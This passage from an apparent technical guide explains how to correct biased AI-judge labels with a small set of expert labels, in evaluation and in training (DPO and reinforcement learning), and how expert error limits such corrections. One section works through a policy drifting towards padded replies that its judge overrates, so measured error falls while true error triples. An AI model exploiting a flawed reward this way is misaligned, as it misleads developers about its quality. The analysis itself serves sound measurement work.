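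### Why an unbiased loss can still produce a bad model

The proof requires the parameters to be fixed before the developer sees the labels. Training instead uses those labels to search for parameters with a low loss, so the resulting loss is too low for the same reason that the best of ten scores is too low. Training a neural network also searches far more possibilities than choosing among ten models does, and the correction is based on only 200 answers.

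Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, rewrite the loss in a way that shows what can go wrong. With n labelled answers out of M in total, training on the corrected loss is equivalent to giving each labelled answer the target

F + (M/n) × (Y − F)

In the example M/n is 51, so an error that the judge missed gets a target of 51 and a false alarm gets −50, although the model can only predict probabilities between 0 and 1. The targets are this large because each labelled answer represents 51 answers. If the model treats similar answers alike, correcting one labelled answer also corrects its predictions for similar answers in the pool. But a flexible model can memorise the 18 disagreements and still reproduce the judge's verdicts on all the other answers.

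The usual loss for yes-or-no predictions then has no minimum. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. For a missed error to which the model gives probability a, the combined loss is

−51 × log(a) + 50 × log(1 − a)

This is about −230 at a = 0.99 and −345 at a = 0.999, and it keeps falling as a approaches 1. An ordinary loss of this kind can't fall below zero.

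Simple models are safer, but training them can still fail. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the corrected loss stays convex (bowl-shaped) for linear, logistic and similar regressions when λ is between 0 and 1. Other convex losses can become non-convex after correction, because the formula subtracts one convex function from another. Even a convex loss may have no minimum. For example, if the corrected error rate is negative, training a logistic model that predicts one rate for all answers will keep pushing that rate towards zero.

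Zhu and colleagues found that minimising the corrected loss directly could make training unstable, so they started with the judge's labels and gradually increased the weight of the correction. The loss is biased until the correction reaches full weight.

### Noise in the gradient

Training also computes gradients from small batches, each with only a few expert labels. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on the resulting noise that increases with the judge's squared error. The method adjusts λ after every batch so that a bad judge has less influence as training continues. However, the bound is loose. With a useless judge, it is four times the variance from the expert labels alone, so it does not guarantee that the method is at least as good as ignoring the judge.

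Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, calculate the variance exactly. In the simplest case, with an unlimited number of verdicts, the smallest variance of an unbiased corrected gradient is (1 − ρ²) times the variance from the expert labels alone, as it is for an error rate. They propose accepting some bias to get below this floor, as shrinkage does for error rates. Their estimate starts from the judge's gradient and applies only a fraction of the correction. For a very large pool, the best fraction is

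bias² / (bias² + variance of the unbiased estimate)

The running example, in which the judge's bias is 5 points, shows why this matters more in training than in evaluation. With 200 labels, the best fraction is 86%, and the typical error falls only from 2.0 to 1.9 points. With a batch of 8 labels, the best fraction is 20%, and the typical error falls from 10 points to 4.5. But over thousands of batches, noise partly averages out and a consistent bias does not, so the best fraction for one batch may not be the best for the final model.

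Frankel and colleagues report that their method did better than earlier unbiased methods when human labels were scarce. In their largest experiments, they fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### What the training experiments found

Zhu and colleagues tested their loss on 120,000 pictures in 100 categories, where it raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points over simple mixing when 20% of the pictures had trusted labels. For 3D object detection on a driving data set, the loss raised the score from 11.6 to 12.3 with a sixteenth of the labels but lowered it from 28.4 to 27.5 with a quarter.

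Later work applies the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, people or a judge pick the better of two outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred one. Pham and colleagues trained two image generators, SD1.5 and SDXL, on two sets of 5,000 pairs. The AI labels came from a vision-language model that agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. The table shows PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image:

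| Labels used for training | SD1.5, first set | SDXL, first set | SD1.5, second set | SDXL, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

On the first set, the correction appears to replace three quarters of the human labels. The second set is uninformative for SD1.5, because quadrupling the human labels made no difference to its score. On the first set, corrected training of SD1.5 still scored 21.90 when the AI labels came from a weaker model that agreed with people only about half the time, no better than a coin flip. Such labels should add almost nothing to the 21.76 from human labels alone, so gains of this size may come from chance or from a side effect of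 the loss. The evaluation used automatic scores and an AI judge, not people.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied a similar correction to language models. In most of their experiments, they simulated an AI judge by reversing 40% of the trusted preferences at random, then restored the trusted labels for 20% of the pairs. These are the trained models' win rates against a baseline text, as measured by automatic graders:

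| Task | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Corrected | Trusted labels for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Replies to users | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Replies to users, with a small model as the judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

These gains do not show that the AI labels were useful. A judge that is wrong at random 40% of the time has a correlation of only 0.2 with evenly split preferences, so by the planning rule for averages it could save 4% of the human labels. The method gives the judge full weight, which would make the variance of an average 60% higher than with the human labels alone. The small model in the last row agreed with the trusted labels on 62% of pairs, only slightly more than the 60% expected from such a judge. Xia and colleagues did not report results from training this method's model on the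 trusted 20% alone, which would settle whether the AI labels helped. Random reversals also differ from the systematic errors of real judges, such as a preference for long replies.

### When training changes the outputs

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, while in reinforcement learning the model being trained, called the policy, keeps producing new outputs. A judge or a reward model (trained to predict people's preferences) scores these outputs, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

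Subtracting the judge's average error from every reward does not change the order of the outputs. It does not change the expected gradient either, because the outputs' probabilities always sum to one. Suppose a sound short reply should score 80 points and does, while a padded reply should score 40 but scores 90. Subtracting the average error of 25 points leaves the padded reply ahead, 65 to 55. A corrected gradient is more useful because it accounts for which outputs in the labelled sample the judge overrates, but it does not correct the reward of any particular unlabelled output.

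The policy also moves towards whatever the judge overrates, so an old correction goes out of date because of the training itself. Suppose experts would reject 16% of plain replies and 60% of padded ones, and the judge flags 14% of the plain replies and none of the padded ones. The developer measures the correction, 4.9 points, when 5% of replies are padded:

| Share of padded replies | Judge's error rate | Judge's rate with the old correction | Experts' error rate |
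|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.3% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 11.9% | 38.0% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 55.6% |

The corrected rate seems to improve while the true rate triples.

Experiments show milder versions of this pattern. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), training on an imperfect reward model sometimes beat training on the true reward for the first few passes through the data. With longer training on the imperfect model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. The judge's average error does not determine how much it harms training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, wrongly giving a mediocre output a very low reward can speed up learning by keeping the policy from getting stuck on that output.

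One remedy is to reweight the old labels. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025) proves that the gradient is unbiased if the developer multiplies each correction by the new policy's probability of the output divided by the old policy's, then divides the result by the labelling probability. In the example, when half the replies are padded, each padded reply in the labelled sample gets a weight of 10 and each plain one about 0.5. The 200 labels then carry about as much information as 38 equally weighted ones, or 12 when 90% of replies are padded.

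For whole texts the weights can be much more extreme. If the new policy makes each of 200 words just 5% more likely, the weight for that text is about 17,000. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of reply that the old policy never produced. Zhu and colleagues also propose a reweighted loss, which is unbiased if either the weights or the judge's labels are right. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that protects against different errors, in the model of human preferences or in the reference policy. It does not use expert labels to correct a judge.

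Xia and colleagues tested reweighting with a second method that recomputes the weights as the policy changes and caps the largest ones. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 66% to 72%, compared with 85% when all labels were trusted. An older method that trained on fixed pairs without this correction reached 73%. The same small language model supplied the trusted labels and graded the results, so the experiment provides little evidence about human preferences.

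The other remedy is to label new outputs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes repeatedly refining the reward model with outputs from the updated policy and new human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies* (2025) collects new data when the policy starts producing actions that its reward model overvalues. There is little evidence on how often developers should label new outputs or how many labels each round needs. Detecting a large failure takes few labels, though. If half the replies in the example were padded, experts would reject about 19 of 50 random replies from the current policy, while the judge would flag only three or four.

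## What if the experts are wrong?

All the estimators so far treat the experts' verdicts as correct, but experts make mistakes too. Write T = 1 when an answer is really wrong and T = 0 when it is acceptable. PPI is unbiased for the experts' average verdict, so

E[PPI estimate] = E[Y] = E[T] + E[Y − T]

On average, the estimate equals the true error rate plus the experts' average error. This sum does not depend on the judge's verdict F, so a better judge cannot remove the experts' error. Power tuning, the chain rule and active inference all converge to the same value, E[Y]. The Rogan-Gladen estimate also does when the experts label outputs from the model under test, because the developer measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity against the experts' labels.

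Suppose the experts in the running example miss a quarter of the real errors and never reject an acceptable answer. If they would call 18% of all answers wrong, the true error rate is 18%/0.75 = 24%. The table shows how often each 95% interval would contain the two rates:

| Method | Margin | Contains the experts' 18% | Contains the true 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 expert labels alone | 5.3 points | 95% | 40% |
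| 200 expert labels with PPI++ | 4.0 points | 95% | 16% |
| 800 expert labels with PPI++ | 2.0 points | 95% | almost never |

Each gain in precision makes the interval less likely to contain the true rate.

### Slips, habits and blind spots

Whether extra work reduces the experts' error depends on its cause. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate momentary lapses, the stable habits of one labeller, and features of an item that mislead even careful people. They found evidence of all three in a data set where several people had labelled the same pairs of sentences. For an error rate, the consequences are:

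| Cause of the experts' errors | Effect of labelling more answers | Effect of more experts per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary slips, such as misreading a line | Bias remains | Bias shrinks quickly |
| One expert's habits, such as strictness about style | Bias remains | Bias shrinks if the experts' habits differ |
| A kind of error that all the experts overlook | Bias remains | Bias remains |

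Like the judge's errors, experts' random slips cancel out over 200 answers only if misses and false alarms are equally common. Suppose an expert reverses the correct verdict on a random 5% of answers. Most answers are acceptable, so most slips are false alarms. The bias is 0.05 × (1 − 2θ), where θ is the true error rate, and it is zero only when θ is 50%. If the experts reported an error rate of 18%, the true rate would be 14.4%. If the true rate were 1%, they would report 5.9%, and most of the answers they marked as errors would be acceptable.

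If three experts slip independently, a majority vote would reduce the slip rate from 5% to 0.7%, and the bias in the 18% case from 3.6 points to about 0.5. If all three believe the same fluent but false argument, the vote will still be wrong.

Grading instructions can also lead graders to miss errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted errors into medical answers and had three models grade the original and altered versions against a rubric, a list of criteria. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always preferring the original, the three models' confidence intervals for wrong dosages ranged from 0.51 to 0.68. Experts who follow the same rubric closely may also overlook a wrong dose if no criterion mentions it.

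### How often experts err or disagree

When two experts disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. The disagreement rate doesn't set a maximum, because experts can agree on a wrong answer.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether a model's reply to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Most cases had two graders, so if every case had a right answer, the average physician would be wrong at least about 11% of the time.

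Few of these disagreements came from generally strict or lenient physicians. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or random. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question raised the odds of disagreement by a factor of about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving experts more context may therefore help more than replacing the strictest ones, although missing context and ambiguous wording together explained only about 3% of the variance.

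Experts can disagree by more than the effect under study. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated research plans from AI agents with and without an added set of skills. The average gap between two experts' ratings of the same plan was larger than the difference between the two kinds of agent. The agreement coefficient was negative, so two ratings of the same plan were no more alike than ratings of different plans. Peer reviewers also disagree. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021, in which a second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted.

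Experts make mistakes even when they have plenty of time. The research group Epoch AI commissioned several hundred difficult mathematics problems for its FrontierMath benchmark. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12 after a human review. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives the original total as 350, so 42% of the problems were faulty.

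### Why a worse judge can look better

If the experts miss some errors, a judge that misses the same ones agrees with them more often. Suppose the true error rate is 24%, the experts catch three quarters of the errors, and the developer can choose between two judges. One is perfect. The other catches 90% of the errors that the experts catch and none of those that they miss. Neither raises false alarms. With 200 expert labels and a pool of 10,000, the results are:

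| | Perfect judge | Judge with the experts' blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors caught | 100% | 68% |
| Judge's uncorrected error rate | 24% | 16.2% |
| Agreement with the experts | 94% | 98.2% |
| Squared correlation with the experts (ρ²) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Average PPI++ estimate | 18% | 18% |
| Margin of the 95% interval | 3.0 points | 2.0 points |

The perfect judge's raw average is right, but the judge seems 6 points too strict when compared with the experts, so the correction lowers the average to their 18%. The other judge is better by every measure that relies on expert labels. A developer who selects judges or rewrites prompts to maximise agreement with the experts will choose the other judge and report a narrower interval around the wrong value.

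Something similar happens when a model is more reliable than its answer key. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six benchmarks. One of these, CMT-Benchmark, had 50 problems with reference solutions, written by experts in condensed matter theory. The auditors repaired the problem or the solution in 29 cases and dropped one problem. Under the same grading procedure, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after the audit, so its apparent error rate fell from 39% to about 13%. Collecting more labels from the old key would only have given a more precise estimate of the 39%.

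For four of the other benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt, so they could find right answers that the key marked wrong, but not wrong answers that matched a faulty key. Some of the increase in those scores may come from this one-sided search.

### Questions with more than one reasonable verdict

Experts can disagree without either being wrong, because whether a reply is "toxic" or "helpful" can depend on context that the grader lacks or on a definition that nobody has settled. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Letting graders select every reasonable verdict reveals indeterminacy that would be hidden if they had to choose one.

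Suppose that, in the running example, the experts consider 24 of the 200 answers clearly wrong and 146 clearly acceptable, and could defend either verdict on the other 30. Forced to choose, they reject 12 of the 30, which gives the familiar 36 out of 200. The developer could defend three error rates:

- 12% if only clear errors count
- 18% if the experts' forced choices decide
- 27% if every answer that someone could reasonably reject counts

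These figures differ by more than the PPI++ margin, and collecting more labels will not show which one the developer needs. A company that filters dangerous medical advice might want the 27% figure, but PPI would return something near 18% because it corrects the judge's estimate towards how the experts settle doubtful cases.

Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices alone cannot show how many answers are doubtful unless the instructions specify how to handle doubtful answers. They then tested how this affects the choice of a judge, using 11 grading tasks and 9 models. Selecting judges by agreement with forced choices gave results up to 31% worse than selecting them by the full sets of reasonable verdicts. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity by forced choices and Mistral Small ranked second worst, but Mistral Small ranked first by sets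 of verdicts. They did not have people's full sets of verdicts for these data, so they simulated them under a range of assumptions. The experiments therefore show how large the problem can be but don't establish its usual size.

Their simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. If the developer has already collected forced-choice ratings, they can collect both kinds of rating on about 100 items and use those to approximately convert the rest.

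Without such a step, expert labels may not distinguish a good grader from a bad one. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis, where a coin flip will always match one of them.

### Checking the labels with a better standard

If a more reliable standard exists but is expensive, the developer can check some of the expert labels against it. This is usually done by adjudication, in which a senior expert or a panel re-examines selected answers.

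Many teams re-check only the answers on which the experts and the judge disagree. In the running example, suppose 48 of the 200 answers are actually wrong and the experts caught 36 of them. Of the 12 they missed, the judge flagged 4 and accepted the other 8. A panel that re-reads only the 18 disagreements will find the 4 but not the 8, so it will raise the estimated error rate to 20%, when the true rate is 24%.

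The panel should also re-read a random sample of the agreements. Suppose it reads the 18 disagreements, the 22 answers that both rejected, and 40 of the 160 that both accepted. If it finds 2 errors among those 40, that scales up to 8 among the 160, and the estimate is (36 + 4 + 8)/200 = 24%. This estimate is imprecise because 2 errors out of 40 are compatible with anything from 2 to about 24 among the 160. The error rate among the 200 answers could be between 21% and 32%, not counting the uncertainty from how the 200 were sampled.

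Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, turn this design into a general estimator by applying the AIPW correction twice. Let A be the panel's verdict. Let g be a prediction of A from the judge's verdict alone, and m a prediction that also uses the ordinary human labels. As before, R is 1 for a labelled answer and p is its labelling probability. V is 1 if the panel reads a labelled answer, which happens with known probability q. The estimate is the average over all answers of

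g + (R/p) × (m − g) + (R/p) × (V/q) × (A − m)

The middle term uses the ordinary labels to correct the judge, and the last term uses the panel's verdicts to correct those labels. If g and m come from separate data, the estimate is unbiased for the panel's average verdict, even if both predict poorly. Every labelled answer must have some chance of reaching the panel, including the ones everyone agrees on.

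In Chew and Williams's simulations, two people labelled about 10% of 50,000 items, and a more reliable adjudicator reviewed 10% to 25% of those. When the analysis treated the two people's majority label as the truth, the 95% intervals for a share contained the true value only 43% to 82% of the time. The intervals for a regression slope never contained it, partly because difficult items misled both people at once. With the double correction, the intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. In the easiest scenario, the correction's typical error for a share was about a fifth lower than with the adjudicated labels alone, but in the hardest the ordinary labels added almost nothing. Chew and Williams point out that any bias in the adjudicator's labels still carries over to the estimate.

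Later events or direct tests can replace the panel. A developer can run a student's program instead of asking experts whether it looks correct, or wait to see whether a diagnosis proves correct. The outcome must measure what the developer cares about and be available for a random sample of cases. If doctors order a biopsy only when a scan looks suspicious, the developer will have no biopsy results for tumours that looked harmless.

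### Planting errors

A developer can use planted errors to measure both the judge's sensitivity and the experts'. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately changed. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by 2 points and 55% of those off by 4, so the measured sensitivity depends heavily on which errors the developer plants.

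The kind of error matters as well as its size. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. It is unknown how closely planted errors resemble those in real papers.

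Planting mistakes does not show how often graders reject sound work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI system that checks papers. It used 90 planted mistakes to measure the share the system detects, and had people check 316 of the system's flags to measure the share that were real mistakes. The second figure still depends on human judgment.

### Estimating the truth from imperfect graders

Latent-class models treat the true label of each answer as unobserved and estimate it from how graders agree and disagree. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the true labels and each grader's error rates together. Its central assumption is conditional independence, which means that among wrong answers, one grader's chance of missing the error does not depend on whether another grader missed it. The same applies to false alarms on correct answers.

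The data must also supply at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. The five unknowns in the running example are the true error rate and the sensitivity and specificity of both the experts and the judge. The four counts in the table add up to 200, so only three are independent. A third independent grader would give seven numbers for seven unknowns. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two graders are enough if they grade two groups with different error rates and each is equally accurate in both, which gives six numbers for six unknowns.

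A simplified version shows how much the estimate depends on the experts and the judge missing errors independently. Suppose neither ever rejects an acceptable answer. The experts caught 22 of the 26 errors that the judge flagged, or 85%. If they also caught 85% of the errors that the judge missed, the total number of errors is 36/(22/26), or about 42.5, and the true rate is 21%. But if the experts and the judge overlook the same kinds of error, the true number could be 48, as in the adjudication example. Both would then have missed 8 errors, rather than the 2.5 implied by independence.

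Language models learn from overlapping data, so the assumption that their errors are independent is hard to defend. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) therefore develops statistical models that allow judges' errors to depend on one another. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) adds a parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts from the same model. It finds that assuming independence makes intervals too narrow and estimated error rates too low. It recommends PPI or a similar correction when the target is an overall rate and a random sample of trusted labels is available, because these methods need weaker assumptions.

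Without any assumption about the graders' errors, the verdicts are consistent with any true rate from 0% to 100%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* by showing that the same verdicts could have come from graders who ignored the truth entirely. Using more models or repetitions does not change this.

### Widening the interval to allow for expert error

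The same paper shows how limits on a grader's accuracy translate into limits on the true rate. It applies the result to language models, but the algebra holds for experts too. If the experts catch at least a share a of the real errors and pass at least a share b of the acceptable answers, then

(expert rate + b − 1)/b ≤ true error rate ≤ expert rate/a

Suppose the developer is confident that the experts catch at least 75% of errors and pass at least 98% of acceptable answers. If the expert rate were exactly 18%, the true rate would be between 16.3% and 24%. To include sampling error, the developer applies the formula on the left to the lower end of the PPI++ interval and the formula on the right to the upper end, which widens the interval from 13.3%–21.2% to 11.5%–28.3%.

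The wider interval does not require the experts and the judge to err independently, but it is only as reliable as the two limits. If the 75% came from experts catching 75 of 100 planted errors, their sensitivity could be as low as 65%, and the upper end would rise to about 32%. More expert labels reduce only the sampling uncertainty, so narrowing the rest of the interval requires better evidence about the experts.

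### When the experts' verdict is the target

Some researchers would deny that a true error rate exists apart from the experts' verdicts. Whether feedback is encouraging or a reply is polite may depend only on what qualified people decide. Chew and Williams define their target for subjective tasks as the label that a stated procedure would produce. On this view, E[Y] is the right target, so PPI needs no correction for expert error, and a judge that detects "errors" no expert would recognise is wrong.

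The view is convincing for questions of taste and for standards that a profession sets itself, but much less so for proofs or doses, because a faulty proof or a wrong dose stays wrong however many experts approve it. Chew and colleagues offer a diagnostic for data sets with several labellers per item. It assesses whether the labels behave as if there were one shared truth or stable differences between people.

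Even when experts set the standard, the developer has to decide whose verdict counts. Suppose all experts would reject 10% of the answers, 40% of experts would reject each answer in another 20%, and none would reject the rest. With one randomly chosen expert per answer, the expected error rate is 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 18%. With a majority vote of three experts it is 17%, and with a majority vote of a very large panel it approaches 10%, because only about 40% of the panel would reject each disputed answer. These figures are all correct but measure different things, so the developer should choose the panel and the voting rule before collecting any labels.
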